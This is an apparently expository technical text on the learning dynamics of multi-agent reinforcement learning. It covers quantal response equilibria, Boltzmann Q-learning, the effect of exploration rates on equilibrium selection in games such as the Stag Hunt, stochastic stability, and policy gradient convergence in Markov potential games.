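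This is the logit version of a broader concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the general definition, which allows any response rule that is continuous, gives every action some probability, and always gives a better action more probability than a worse one. The epsilon-greedy rule does not qualify because its action probabilities jump when the best action changes, and it gives the second-best action no more probability than the worst.

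As $T$ goes to infinity, all the exponents go to zero and each agent chooses uniformly at random. As $T$ goes to zero, an action whose expected reward is $d$ below the best has a probability, relative to the best action, of $e^{-d/T}$, which also goes to zero. Only best responses keep any probability, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium. In the door game with $T=2$, there is a resting point where each robot goes left 99.3% of the time, for an expected reward of about 9.9. At $T=4$, each goes left 85.5% of the time and the expected reward is 7.5. From $T=5$ upwards, the only resting point is the one where each robot goes left or right with equal probability.

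Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any quantal response equilibrium. Suppose the right-hand door is bricked up, so that (left, left) pays 10 and every other pair pays 0. Both robots going right is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But at any $T$ above zero, B sometimes goes left, which makes left the better door for A, so A goes left more than half the time. No quantal response equilibrium therefore lies near (right, right), however small $T$ is.

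### A quantity that rises along every path

Knowing the resting points does not reveal whether learning reaches one. For potential games, Leonardos and Piliouras answer this with a single function. They allow weighted potential games, in which agent $i$'s gain from a change of action equals the change in the potential times a fixed positive weight $w_i$. If someone trebled all of B's rewards in the door game, for example, the same potential would serve with $w_B=3$. The function adds to the expected potential $\Phi$ a term for each agent's randomness:

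$$F(\pi)=\Phi(\pi)+\sum_i\frac{T_i}{w_i}\,H(\pi_i),\qquad H(\pi_i)=-\sum_a\pi_i(a)\ln\pi_i(a).$$

The entropy $H$ of a policy is zero when the agent always plays the same action and largest when it plays all actions equally often. The table gives $F$ for three joint policies in the door game, where both weights are 1.

| | Potential | Total entropy | $F$ at $T=2$ | $F$ at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
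| Always opposite doors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 5 | 1.39 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| Always the same door | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At $T=2$, $F$ peaks at 10.03, where both robots use the same door 99.3% of the time. At $T=10$, the entropy outweighs the rewards, and $F$ peaks where the robots choose doors by coin toss.

To see why $F$ rises, write $g_i(a)=r_i(a)-T\ln\pi_i(a)$, an action's reward plus a bonus for being rare. The whole equation of motion then takes the replicator form, with $g_i$ in place of the reward. When the weights are all 1 and the agents share the same $\alpha$ and $T$, the rate of change of $F$ is

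$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_i\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_i}\big[g_i(a)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

A variance is never negative. It is zero only if $g_i$ has the same value for all of the agent's actions, which is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium. So $F$ rises everywhere except at these equilibria.

Because $F$ always rises, the joint policies cannot cycle, just as one-at-a-time changes cannot cycle in a potential game. $F$ also has an upper limit, so it approaches a final value along any path, and the joint policies that the path keeps coming back near must all share that value. A path that starts from one of these policies stays among them, so $F$ cannot rise there and each of them must be a resting point. Leonardos and Piliouras conclude that in every weighted potential game the path converges to a connected set of quantal response equilibria. If the equilibria are isolated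 points, the path converges to one of them. The result holds for any number of agents and actions, and each agent may have its own learning rate and exploration rate.

Claus and Boutilier's argument that each switch of action raises the shared reward uses the same idea, but it requires exploration to die out, whereas $T$ stays constant here. The path need not end at the best equilibrium. In the climbing game at low $T$, $F$ has one peak near (a, a) and a lower one near (b, b), and a path that starts on the slopes of the lower peak ends at that peak.

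Without a potential, there is no such function to rely on. Leonardos and Piliouras prove a weaker result for arbitrary games, that each agent's regret stays bounded. Regret is how much more total reward the agent would have earned by playing the best fixed policy in hindsight, where reward includes $T$ times the entropy. For a robot that starts by choosing between two actions with equal probability, the bound is $(T/\alpha)\ln 2$. With $T=2$ and $\alpha=0.01$ this is 139, equal to the reward from about 14 perfect rounds, however long the run lasts. Agents can have bounded regret even if their joint behaviour never settles.

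### Local stability and the separation of nearby paths

For two actions, the equation becomes simpler if it tracks the logarithm of the odds. Let $z_A=\ln[\pi_A(\text{left})/\pi_A(\text{right})]$, and let $q$ be B's probability of going left. In the door game

$$\frac{dz_A}{dt}=\alpha\left[\frac{20q-10}{T}-z_A\right].$$

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coordinates for any number of actions. Exploration pulls the preference towards zero in proportion to its current value. The preference therefore reflects past reward differences, with older ones counting less. With $\alpha=0.01$, the influence of a difference falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 rounds.

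To test whether a resting point is stable, we move the joint policy slightly away from it and check whether the deviation grows. Near the resting point where both robots choose by coin toss, $q-\tfrac12$ is about $z_B/4$, so $dz_A/dt\approx\alpha(5z_B/T-z_A)$, and the equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. If both robots lean equally towards the same door, the lean changes at $\alpha(5/T-1)$ times its size. If they lean equally towards opposite doors, the factor is $-\alpha(5/T+1)$. These two factors are the eigenvalues of the linearised equations at the resting point.

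At $T=2$ the eigenvalues are $1.5\alpha$ and $-3.5\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, a small lean towards the same door grows about 4.5-fold in 100 rounds, while opposite leans die out. This growth lets independent Boltzmann learners agree on a door. At $T=10$ both eigenvalues are negative and the robots return to tossing coins. Geng and colleagues prove that, in general, a resting point is stable exactly when the strongest amplification through the rewards (the largest real part of the reward feedback's eigenvalues) is smaller than the exploration rate. In the door game, the coin tosses are therefore stable exactly when $T>5$.

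Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the imaginary part makes the joint policy circle the resting point. Suppose A earns 1 when the robots match and B earns 1 when they do not. The only resting point is again the pair of coin tosses, and its eigenvalues are $\alpha(-1\pm i/2T)$. Their real part is negative, so the joint policy spirals inwards.

Eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near one point, but for two agents with two actions each, another argument covers the whole space of joint policies. As the starting points in any patch of the $(z_A,z_B)$ plane move, the area of the patch shrinks at the rate $2\alpha$. Only the exploration term changes the area, because the expected reward of each action does not depend on the agent's own policy. A closed cycle is therefore impossible, since the region inside it would have to keep its area. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player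 Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) accordingly found that any exploration rate above zero guarantees convergence in such games, to resting points that generally differ from the Nash equilibria. With more agents or more actions, the volume still shrinks in a single-state game, but in three or more dimensions this does not rule out cycles or chaos.

Detecting chaos requires another measurement, the largest Lyapunov exponent. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance apart, the distance between them grows or shrinks on average like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the exponent. The copies converge if $\lambda$ is negative. If $\lambda$ stays positive while the motion remains within bounds, the system is chaotic. At $\lambda=0.01$ per step, a difference of one part in a million grows to order one in about 1,400 steps, beyond which prediction is no longer feasible. Barfuss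 and colleagues compute the exponent by repeatedly evaluating the Jacobian along a path. The Jacobian is the table of how each agent's next policy responds to small changes in the current policies.

### Fast values and slow policies

An equation of motion can also be derived from actor–critic learning, which stores the policy separately from the value estimates. The critic estimates the values of actions, and the actor uses these estimates to adjust the policy. Geng and colleagues give the policy a far smaller learning rate than the values. Because the policies then change slowly, each agent faces an almost stationary problem, and its estimates come close to the true values for the current joint policy. The policy equation can therefore use the true values directly. The resulting equation has the same replicator and exploration terms, and it extends to several states if long-run values replace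 immediate rewards.

The policy has to change much more slowly than the value estimates. Geng and colleagues compared their equations with simulations that used a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ for the values and $10^{-7}$ for the policy, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Boltzmann Q-learning has no such gap between the two rates, because every new value estimate immediately changes the policy.

### Which algorithm the equation describes

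The smooth equation assumes that every action's estimate moves in every round. In ordinary Q-learning an estimate moves only when the agent plays that action, so its average change per round is

$$\alpha\,\pi_i(a)\,[\,r_i(a)-Q_i(a)\,].$$

The extra factor $\pi_i(a)$ leaves the resting points unchanged, since the bracket is zero there, but it alters the path to them. Suppose an agent with $T=1$ values two actions at 8 and 7, and both rewards then fall by 3, to 5 and 4. The agent plays the better action 73% of the time. Under the smooth equation, both estimates initially fall at the rate $3\alpha$, so the policy does not change. Under the ordinary algorithm, the better action's estimate initially falls at the rate $2.19\alpha$ and the other's at $0.81\alpha$, so the agent shifts towards the worse action for a time because it tries the better one more often.

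An agent whose estimates are already 5 and 4 has the same policy, but its estimates don't change. The policy alone therefore no longer determines what happens next, so an equation in the probabilities alone cannot describe ordinary Q-learning. In a repeated single-state game, the discount factor also matters because it adds the same amount to every action's target, and this amount cancels only if all the estimates move together.

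Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, note that the 2003 derivation made this assumption without stating it and that several later papers do not mention the discrepancy. Their own model, which keeps the factor $\pi_i(a)$, can oscillate where the smooth equation converges. Kaisers and Tuyls had traced the mismatch to the update frequencies in 2010, and they responded by changing the algorithm. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning takes larger steps for rarer actions. In a single-state game without discounting the update is

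$$Q_i(a)\leftarrow Q_i(a)+\alpha\,\min\!\left(\frac{c}{\pi_i(a)},\,1\right)[\,r_i-Q_i(a)\,],$$

where $c$ is a small constant. An action played with probability $\pi_i(a)$ then moves on average at the rate $\alpha c$, whatever that probability is, and the smooth equation applies with $\alpha c$ in place of $\alpha$. The cap of 1 keeps the steps from becoming too large, but it also ends the correction for actions rarer than $c$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $c=0.01$, the rule corrects every action that the agent plays at least 1% of the time, and learning proceeds at an effective rate of 0.001.

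Batch learning also makes the estimates move together. Barfuss and colleagues let the agents play $K$ rounds with fixed policies and then update each estimate once, using the average over the rounds in which the agent played that action. As $K$ grows without limit, every action occurs in the batch and its average reward approaches $r_i(a)$. In a single-state game the new policy is then

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\alpha r_i(a)/T}.$$

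With $\alpha=1$ the agent jumps to the Boltzmann response to the others' current policies, and with a smaller $\alpha$ it moves part of the way there. This stepwise rule follows the smooth equation closely when $\alpha$ is small but can overshoot when $\alpha$ is large. In a stepwise rule, a resting point is stable if each eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. In the game where A wants to match and B does not, the eigenvalues at $T=0.2$ are $1-\alpha\pm2.5\alpha i$, so the coin tosses are stable only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.28, although the smooth equation converges to them at every learning rate. Barfuss and colleagues saw this effect in a two-state relative of that game. With $\alpha=0.02$ and little weight on future rewards, Q-learners reached the coin tosses after about 600 steps. With $\alpha=0.8$ the learners circled the coin tosses indefinitely, earning roughly the same average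 reward.

Real batches are finite, so they can miss rare actions. If the rounds are independent, an action with probability $\pi$ occurs at least once in a batch of $K$ rounds with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. For an action played 1% of the time, this probability is 1% at $K=1$ (the ordinary algorithm), 63% at $K=100$ and nearly 100% at $K=1{,}000$. Goll and colleagues cite earlier work in which the batch equation matched simulations for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not for smaller ones.

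Finite batches also leave random noise in the updates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, show that this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times larger has a tenth of the noise. They simulated a learner playing against itself in a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The rate at which it switched from defection to cooperation fell exponentially as the batches grew. The smooth equation cannot reproduce these switches because, at a fixed exploration rate, its paths never leave the basin of attraction they start in.

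## How the exploration rate decides which equilibrium is reached

In practice, learners usually start with a high exploration rate $T$ and lower it, and some raise it again later to escape a poor outcome. Changing $T$ moves the resting points and can remove the one the agents currently occupy.

### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Leonardos and Piliouras use the following rewards, with A's listed first:

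| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives both agents a higher payoff. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means that hare earns more on average than stag (1.75 versus 1.5) against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. More generally, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each agent would incur by deviating alone. Here the products are $1\times1=1$ for stag and $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ for hare.

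If B hunts stag with probability $x$, A can expect $3x$ from stag and $2x+1.5(1-x)$ from hare. The difference, $2.5x-1.5$, is zero at $x=0.6$, so the third Nash equilibrium has both agents hunting stag 60% of the time. At a common exploration rate $T$, a quantal response equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability $x$ must satisfy

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{2.5x-1.5}{T}.$$

The table gives the solutions for several values of $T$, as the probability of hunting stag.

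| $T$ | Mostly stag | Middle | Mostly hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.3% | 64.9% | 0.06% |
| 0.30 | 94.8% | 70.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.35 | 88.3% | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.37 | none | none | 1.9% |
| 1.00 | none | none | 34.7% |

A resting point is stable if $T$ exceeds the amplification through the rewards, which here is $2.5x(1-x)$. At $T=0.3$, the amplification is 0.12 at the mostly-stag resting point and 0.52 at the middle one, so the first is stable and the second is not. For two agents with the same policy, the middle resting point separates the two basins of attraction.

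As $T$ rises, this boundary moves up towards the stag solution until the two merge and vanish. Kianercy and Galstyan find the merging point from the fact that the two sides of the equation, drawn as curves, then touch without crossing. Their slopes must be equal, so

$$\frac{1}{x(1-x)}=\frac{2.5}{T}.$$

This and the equilibrium condition give $x\approx0.824$ and $T\approx0.363$. When a stable and an unstable resting point disappear in this way, the change is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Raising $T$ from 0.35 to 0.37 reduces how often the agents hunt stag from 88% of the time to 2%. The extra exploration makes their behaviour less random because it moves them to an equilibrium where the better action has a larger advantage.

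A burst of exploration above the threshold moves the agents from stag to hare only if it lasts long enough, and the move is slow just above the threshold. Suppose the agents have settled on stag at $T=0.3$ and learn at $\alpha=0.01$. According to the smooth equation, they need about 2,500 rounds at $T=0.37$ before a return to $T=0.3$ would leave them in the hare basin. At $T=1$ they need about 130.

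### Why lowering the rate does not undo the change

If $T$ now falls back to 0.2, the stag equilibrium exists again, but the agents stay with hare. Once both hunt stag less than half the time, hare is worth at least 0.25 more than stag to each of them, so they keep estimating a higher value for hare. Boltzmann choice gives the action with the higher estimate more than half the probability at every $T$, so both agents continue to hunt stag less than half the time, however their exploration rates change.

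The outcome depends on the path $T$ took as well as its final value, a property called hysteresis. Two pairs of agents with the same reward structure and learning rules can both end at $T=0.2$, yet one pair earns nearly 3 per round and the other 1.5 because the second pair once explored more. This holds for the smooth equation, which has no randomness. Random fluctuations in real learners could in principle carry them back to the higher-earning equilibrium.

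A single exploring agent can also cause the switch from stag to hare. Suppose A explores while B almost always takes its best action. B keeps hunting stag as long as A hunts stag more than 60% of the time. While B hunts stag, A's log-odds for stag are $1/T$, so A's probability of hunting stag falls to 60% at an exploration rate of $T=1/\ln 1.5\approx2.47$. Above that rate B switches to hare, and A then does too. This is nearly seven times the rate needed to cause the switch when both agents explore.

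### Two classes of coordination game

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that every two-agent, two-action coordination game with a risk-dominant equilibrium belongs to one of two classes. In one class, the quantal response equilibria for all pairs of exploration rates form a single connected surface, while in the other they form separate pieces.

The equilibria of the Stag Hunt fall into separate sets. If A hunts stag more than half the time at an equilibrium, stag must be the better action for A, so B must hunt stag more than 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, A must also hunt stag more than 60% of the time. So whatever the two exploration rates are, neither agent hunts stag between 50% and 60% of the time at any equilibrium. Rising exploration pushes agents that mostly hunt stag towards 50%, so at some point they have to jump across this gap to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

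Leonardos and Piliouras describe this as the case of aligned interests, in which both agents prefer the same equilibrium. In their simulations of this case, enough exploration by even one agent led to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever the starting point. Their proof instead requires both agents to prefer the same action against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. A game can meet the first condition but not the second. If B's reward for hunting hare while A hunts stag drops from 2 to 0, both agents still earn most when both hunt stag. But against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability, A prefers hare and B prefers stag, so the game belongs to the other class.

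The standard example of that other class is the Battle of the Sexes. For the two robots choosing doors, a match on the left pays A 1.5 and B 1, a match on the right pays A 1 and B 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. Neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Matching on the right is risk-dominant, since $1\times2$ exceeds $1.5\times1$, but A would still go left if B chose a door by tossing a coin.

Suppose both robots explore so much that they choose between the doors almost at random. If A stops exploring first, it settles on the left, and B then does best to go left too. If B stops first, both end up on the right. If they lower a shared $T$, then at $T=1$ A goes left 48% of the time and B 36%. The right-hand door is by then better for both, and they settle there as $T$ falls further. Leonardos and Piliouras likewise kept one agent's schedule the same and obtained different outcomes by changing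 the other's.

### The cusp

The connected surface has two lines of saddle-node bifurcations that appear to meet at a point called a cusp. The original door game, where a match on either side gives both robots a reward of 10, illustrates this. Suppose we move some reward from one door to the other, keeping the sum at 20. Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas give the largest difference between the two rewards at which both doors still have a stable resting point. This difference is about 7.2 at $T=2$, about 1.2 at $T=4$, and zero at $T=5$, which is where the cusp lies.

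On a map with $T$ on one axis and the difference between the doors on the other, the region with two stable outcomes is therefore a wedge whose tip, the cusp, lies at $T=5$ with equal doors. If the settings cross a side of the wedge, one of the two outcomes disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, and robots at that outcome jump to the other. If the doors are equal, raising $T$ takes the settings out through the tip, and the robots' preference fades gradually until they are equally likely to choose either door. When $T$ falls again, a small push decides which door they choose. Robots can also switch doors without a jump if the settings follow a path around the tip. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two axes are the robots' separate exploration rates, so the timing of each schedule matters.

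Unequal exploration can even create an outcome that has no counterpart among the Nash equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan study a game in which A has a dominant action, one that is better whatever B does. Its advantage over A's other action is about 1.1 if B chooses the matching action and only about 0.1 otherwise. B does better by matching only if A takes the dominant action more than about 80% of the time. In the single Nash equilibrium, both agents match. If B hardly explores and A's exploration rate is between about 0.07 and 0.79, there is also a second stable outcome, in which B does not match. A's dominant action then has only a small advantage, so A chooses it less than 80% of the time, which keeps B from matching. If A's exploration rate is below this range, only the matching outcome remains. If it is above the range, only the second outcome remains, because A would choose its dominant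 action less than 80% of the time even if B matched.

### What exploration can gain or cost

There is no limit to how much agents can gain or lose by exploring. Leonardos and Piliouras prove this with two families of games, one for losses and one for gains. For any number $M$, the first has these rewards for either agent:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | $2M$ | 0 |
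| **Play 2** | $2M-1$ | 2 |

Compared with action 2, action 1 earns an agent 1 more if its partner plays 1 and 2 less if its partner plays 2, whatever $M$ is. Changing $M$ therefore has no effect on how the agents learn. The risk-dominant equilibrium is (2, 2), where both agents play action 2. Agents that start near (1, 1) and explore little stay there and earn $2M$ each, while agents that explore enough end at (2, 2) and earn 2 each, which is 99% less when $M=100$.

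Replacing the 0 with 1.5 makes (1, 1) risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Agents that start near (2, 2) then earn 2 if they explore little and $2M$ if they explore enough. These games show that both extremes are possible, but not how often either occurs. They also show why an agent cannot detect the danger from its own incentives, because the large reward depends on what its partner does and so barely affects the comparison between the agent's own actions.

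Leonardos and Piliouras tested two schedules for the exploration rate. In explore-then-exploit, the rate starts high and falls steadily to zero. In the cyclical schedule, it starts low, peaks about halfway through and then falls to zero. In the Stag Hunt, every combination of the two schedules led to both agents hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Agents also reached the risk-dominant equilibrium in a game where it was the better one, and there exploration helped.

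They also ran the cyclical schedule in a potential game with two agents, ten actions each and randomly drawn potential values, the highest of which was 10. They started one run near each of the 100 joint actions. Before exploration peaked, the runs had settled at different local optima. At the peak, the agents in every run chose almost uniformly among their actions, and as exploration fell, all the runs moved to the global optimum. When one agent explored less, all 100 runs, including those that had started near the global optimum, again ended at a single point, but its potential was 9.561.

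In this game, exploration removed the effect of the starting point but did not ensure a good result. At high $T$, the function $F$, which adds the agents' entropy to the potential, has a single peak. The agents follow that peak as $T$ falls, and the equilibrium they reach depends on how each agent's exploration rate is lowered. A further experiment used a game that rewarded only matching actions. All runs with strong exploration reached the best match, worth 10, while runs with weaker exploration averaged 8.559. These are single examples, so they do not show how often a given schedule succeeds.

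Raising the exploration rate can also reduce several possible outcomes to one in large games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) analysed games with many actions and randomly drawn, positively correlated payoffs. Q-learning converged to the same resting point from every start when the exploration rate was above a critical value, but below that value the outcome depended on the start. The critical value was higher when the agents' payoffs were more closely aligned.

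### Noise that never stops

In the smooth equation, agents at a stable equilibrium stay there as long as $T$ does not change. If they occasionally make random mistakes, enough mistakes at once can move them out of any equilibrium. Over a very long time they visit every equilibrium, and the question is where they spend most of that time.

Two papers from 1993 showed which equilibrium is reached in coordination games. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied agents who choose a best response to incomplete information about past play and sometimes err. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful actions spread while random mutations continue. Both papers identify the stochastically stable states, in which the system still spends a positive share of its time as the probability of a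 mistake goes to zero.

The method is to count the simultaneous mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose 100 agents play the Stag Hunt with one another, each choosing a best response to the current mix of actions. Hare is the better choice when fewer than 60 agents hunt stag, and stag is better when more than 60 do. Leaving the all-stag equilibrium therefore takes 41 mistakes, while leaving all-hare takes 61. If each agent errs independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, leaving all-hare is roughly $\varepsilon^{20}$ times as likely as leaving all-stag. This factor vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Kandori and colleagues prove that the risk-dominant equilibrium, here all-hare, is selected in this way in every symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, meaning equilibria where an agent does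 strictly worse by switching.

This agrees with the effect of raising and lowering $T$, but may be a poor guide to a finite training run. At an error rate of 1%, the probability that 41 of the 100 agents err in the same round is about $10^{-54}$, so a population that starts with stag would keep hunting stag for any realistic length of time. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) raises the same concern, noting that stochastic stability describes behaviour in the very long run, when the starting point no longer matters, and requires the noise to approach zero.

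The result also depends on how agents learn and err. If stag hunters made mistakes with probability $\varepsilon^2$ and hare hunters with probability $\varepsilon$, leaving stag would be as unlikely as 82 ordinary mistakes and leaving hare as unlikely as 61, so stag would be selected. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* cites a 1996 result by Robson and Vega-Redondo that randomly matched agents who copy whoever earned most select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) gives a counterexample showing that even Young's original process need not select a risk-dominant equilibrium when there are more than two actions.

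### Learners with aspirations

Recent work applies this analysis to independent learners that use only their own rewards. In perturbed learning automata, an agent stores no value estimates and adjusts its action probabilities directly. It usually draws an action from its policy $\pi_i$, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it "trembles" and picks one uniformly at random. After playing action $a$ it updates

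$$\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i+\alpha\,\phi_i\,(e_a-\pi_i),$$

where $e_a$ is the policy that always plays $a$. In the plain version $\phi_i$ is the reward $r_i$, which must be positive. Every action the agent plays becomes more likely, and a higher reward strengthens it more.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, adds an aspiration level $\rho_i$, a slowly moving average of the agent's past rewards. The strength of the update becomes

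$$\phi_i=\begin{cases}r_i & \text{if } r_i\ge\rho_i\\ \max\{h,\;r_i+\zeta(r_i-\rho_i)\} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a small constant $h>0$ and a constant $\zeta>0$ that sets how much disappointment weakens the update. An action that pays less than the agent is used to thus gains little probability. Part A proves that, as trembles become rare, long-run play concentrates on states in which every agent always plays the same action. It leaves open which of these states the agents favour.

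The sequel, Chasparis's *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), narrows them down. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint action, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to a Nash equilibrium in which each agent plays a single action. All potential games have this property. In a weakly acyclic game, every stochastically stable state is such an equilibrium if rewards are positive, any noise in them is small, and an agent always loses reward when its deviation alone moves play from an equilibrium to a joint action that is not an equilibrium. The result holds for any number of agents and requires no communication. It applies in the limit as the trembles, the step size $\alpha$ and the constant $h$ all become small.

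For a Stag Hunt, Chasparis also proves which equilibrium the agents select. Each agent gets 5 if both play A and 4 if both play B. If they choose differently, the one playing A gets 1 and the other gets 3. An agent loses 2 by deviating alone from (A, A) and 3 by deviating alone from (B, B), so (B, B) is risk-dominant. Plain automata spend almost all their time at (B, B) in the long run, while the aspiration-based ones select (A, A).

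With aspirations, both equilibria are equally hard to leave, because an agent that deviates alone from either one receives less than it aspires to and so updates with only the minimum strength $h$. The equilibria differ in how strongly agents reinforce the step that reaches them from a mismatch. This reinforcement is stronger for (A, A), because the agent that completes (A, A) receives 5 and the one that completes (B, B) receives 4.

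In games with more agents or actions, the selected equilibrium need not be the best one. Chasparis shows that the selection depends on the whole sequence of improvements leading to an equilibrium, and that each improvement is more likely when it gives the agent making it a larger reward. Agents can therefore spend different amounts of time at two equilibria with identical rewards.

Simulations of the Stag Hunt gave the predicted outcomes. Over ten runs of each length, the share of rounds spent at (A, A) stayed small for plain automata and approached 1 for the aspiration-based ones as the runs grew longer. But the mechanism in the simulations was probably not the one in the proof, because with the simulated values $\alpha=0.06$ and $h=0.04$, the paper's formula gives a chance of around $e^{-685}$ that a single tremble leads out of (B, B).

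A more plausible route is that both agents tremble to A in the same round, which happens about once in 2,500 rounds at the simulated tremble rate of 4%. Both then receive 5 when they are used to 4, and each immediately raises its probability of A by 0.3. Two agents that tremble from A to B together receive 4 when they are used to 5, and their probabilities hardly change. The proof excludes double trembles because they become negligible as trembles grow rare, but at practical rates they may account for most switches from B to A.

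## When convergence to an equilibrium can be proved, and when it cannot

The convergence guarantees for the smooth equation and Chasparis's automata are for games with a single state. In a game with several states, an agent's action also affects which state comes next, and therefore the rewards that all agents can earn later. A potential function must then reflect long-run values as well as immediate rewards.

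### Potential games with several states

Let $V_i(s;\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ under the joint policy $\pi$. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if a single function $\Phi$ satisfies

$$V_i(s;\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V_i(s;\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=\Phi(s;\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(s;\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

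for every agent, every state and all policies. Equivalently, each agent's value is the potential plus a term that does not depend on that agent's own policy. Every game with one shared reward and discount factor qualifies. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, give routing as another example: agents travel through a network to the same destination, and the delay on each link depends on how many of them use it.

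A game can fail this definition even if each of its states, taken alone, is a potential game. The door game in which B receives a bonus of 3 whenever A goes left is a potential game when played once. Suppose instead that the robots keep trying until they match, a match ends the task, and $\gamma=0.9$. If A always goes left, B earns 13 by matching at once. By jamming the table forever, B earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 30. B now controls how long the bonus lasts, and no potential exists. If one did, the gains of the robots that switch would add up to zero when the robots take turns changing doors until they are back where they started. Here they add up to 27 or $-27$, depending on the direction.

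Leonardos and colleagues construct a more extreme case with two states. A earns 2 per round in one state and B earns 2 per round in the other, whatever they do, so there is no conflict over immediate rewards in either state. But the agents stay in the current state if their actions match and move to the other if they differ. In A's state, A therefore gains from matching and B from not matching, and there is no equilibrium in which both play deterministic policies. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game is not one. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, for instance if the agents receive each other's rewards one step later.

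If each state is a potential game, the whole game is a Markov potential game when either the agents' actions do not affect the transitions between states or all agents receive the same reward.

### Separate steps up a common potential

In a policy gradient method, an agent adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own value fastest:

$$\pi_i\leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}\big[\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi)\big].$$

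Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection maps the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In a Markov potential game, $\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$, because the difference between $V_i$ and $\Phi$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own policy. If all agents update simultaneously with the same $\eta$, their steps add up to one gradient step on $\Phi$, even though no agent has access to $\Phi$.

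In the original door game, if A goes left with probability $p=0.9$ and B with probability $q=0.2$, their expected reward is 2.6. Its derivative is $20q-10=-6$ with respect to $p$ and $20p-10=8$ with respect to $q$. With a step size of $\eta=0.01$, one step moves the robots to $p=0.84$ and $q=0.28$, and the expected reward rises to about 3.5. With $\eta=0.2$, they overshoot to $p=0$ and $q=1$, then swap doors at every step and never match. The separate steps equal a joint step at any $\eta$, but the potential is guaranteed to rise only if $\eta$ is small.

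Leonardos and colleagues prove that a safe size is

$$\eta=\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. For two agents with two actions each and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 0.00014.

The potential can stop rising at a joint policy that no small change improves but a larger change might, so a proof of convergence to an equilibrium must also rule out such larger gains for each agent. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, in which a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, provided the starting distribution gives every state some probability. A joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium if no agent can improve by following its own gradient. This equilibrium need not maximise the potential. For example, robots that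 start with equally strong preferences for opposite doors, say $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, end up choosing doors by coin toss and earn only half the possible reward. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether most starting points lead to deterministic equilibria instead.

An $\epsilon$-equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients, agents reach one within a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold multiplies the bound by 100. If agents estimate their gradients from sampled episodes, the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, and the same reduction multiplies it by a million. Both bounds guarantee an $\epsilon$-equilibrium at some step of the run, not necessarily the last, and the agents have no simple way to tell which step it is.

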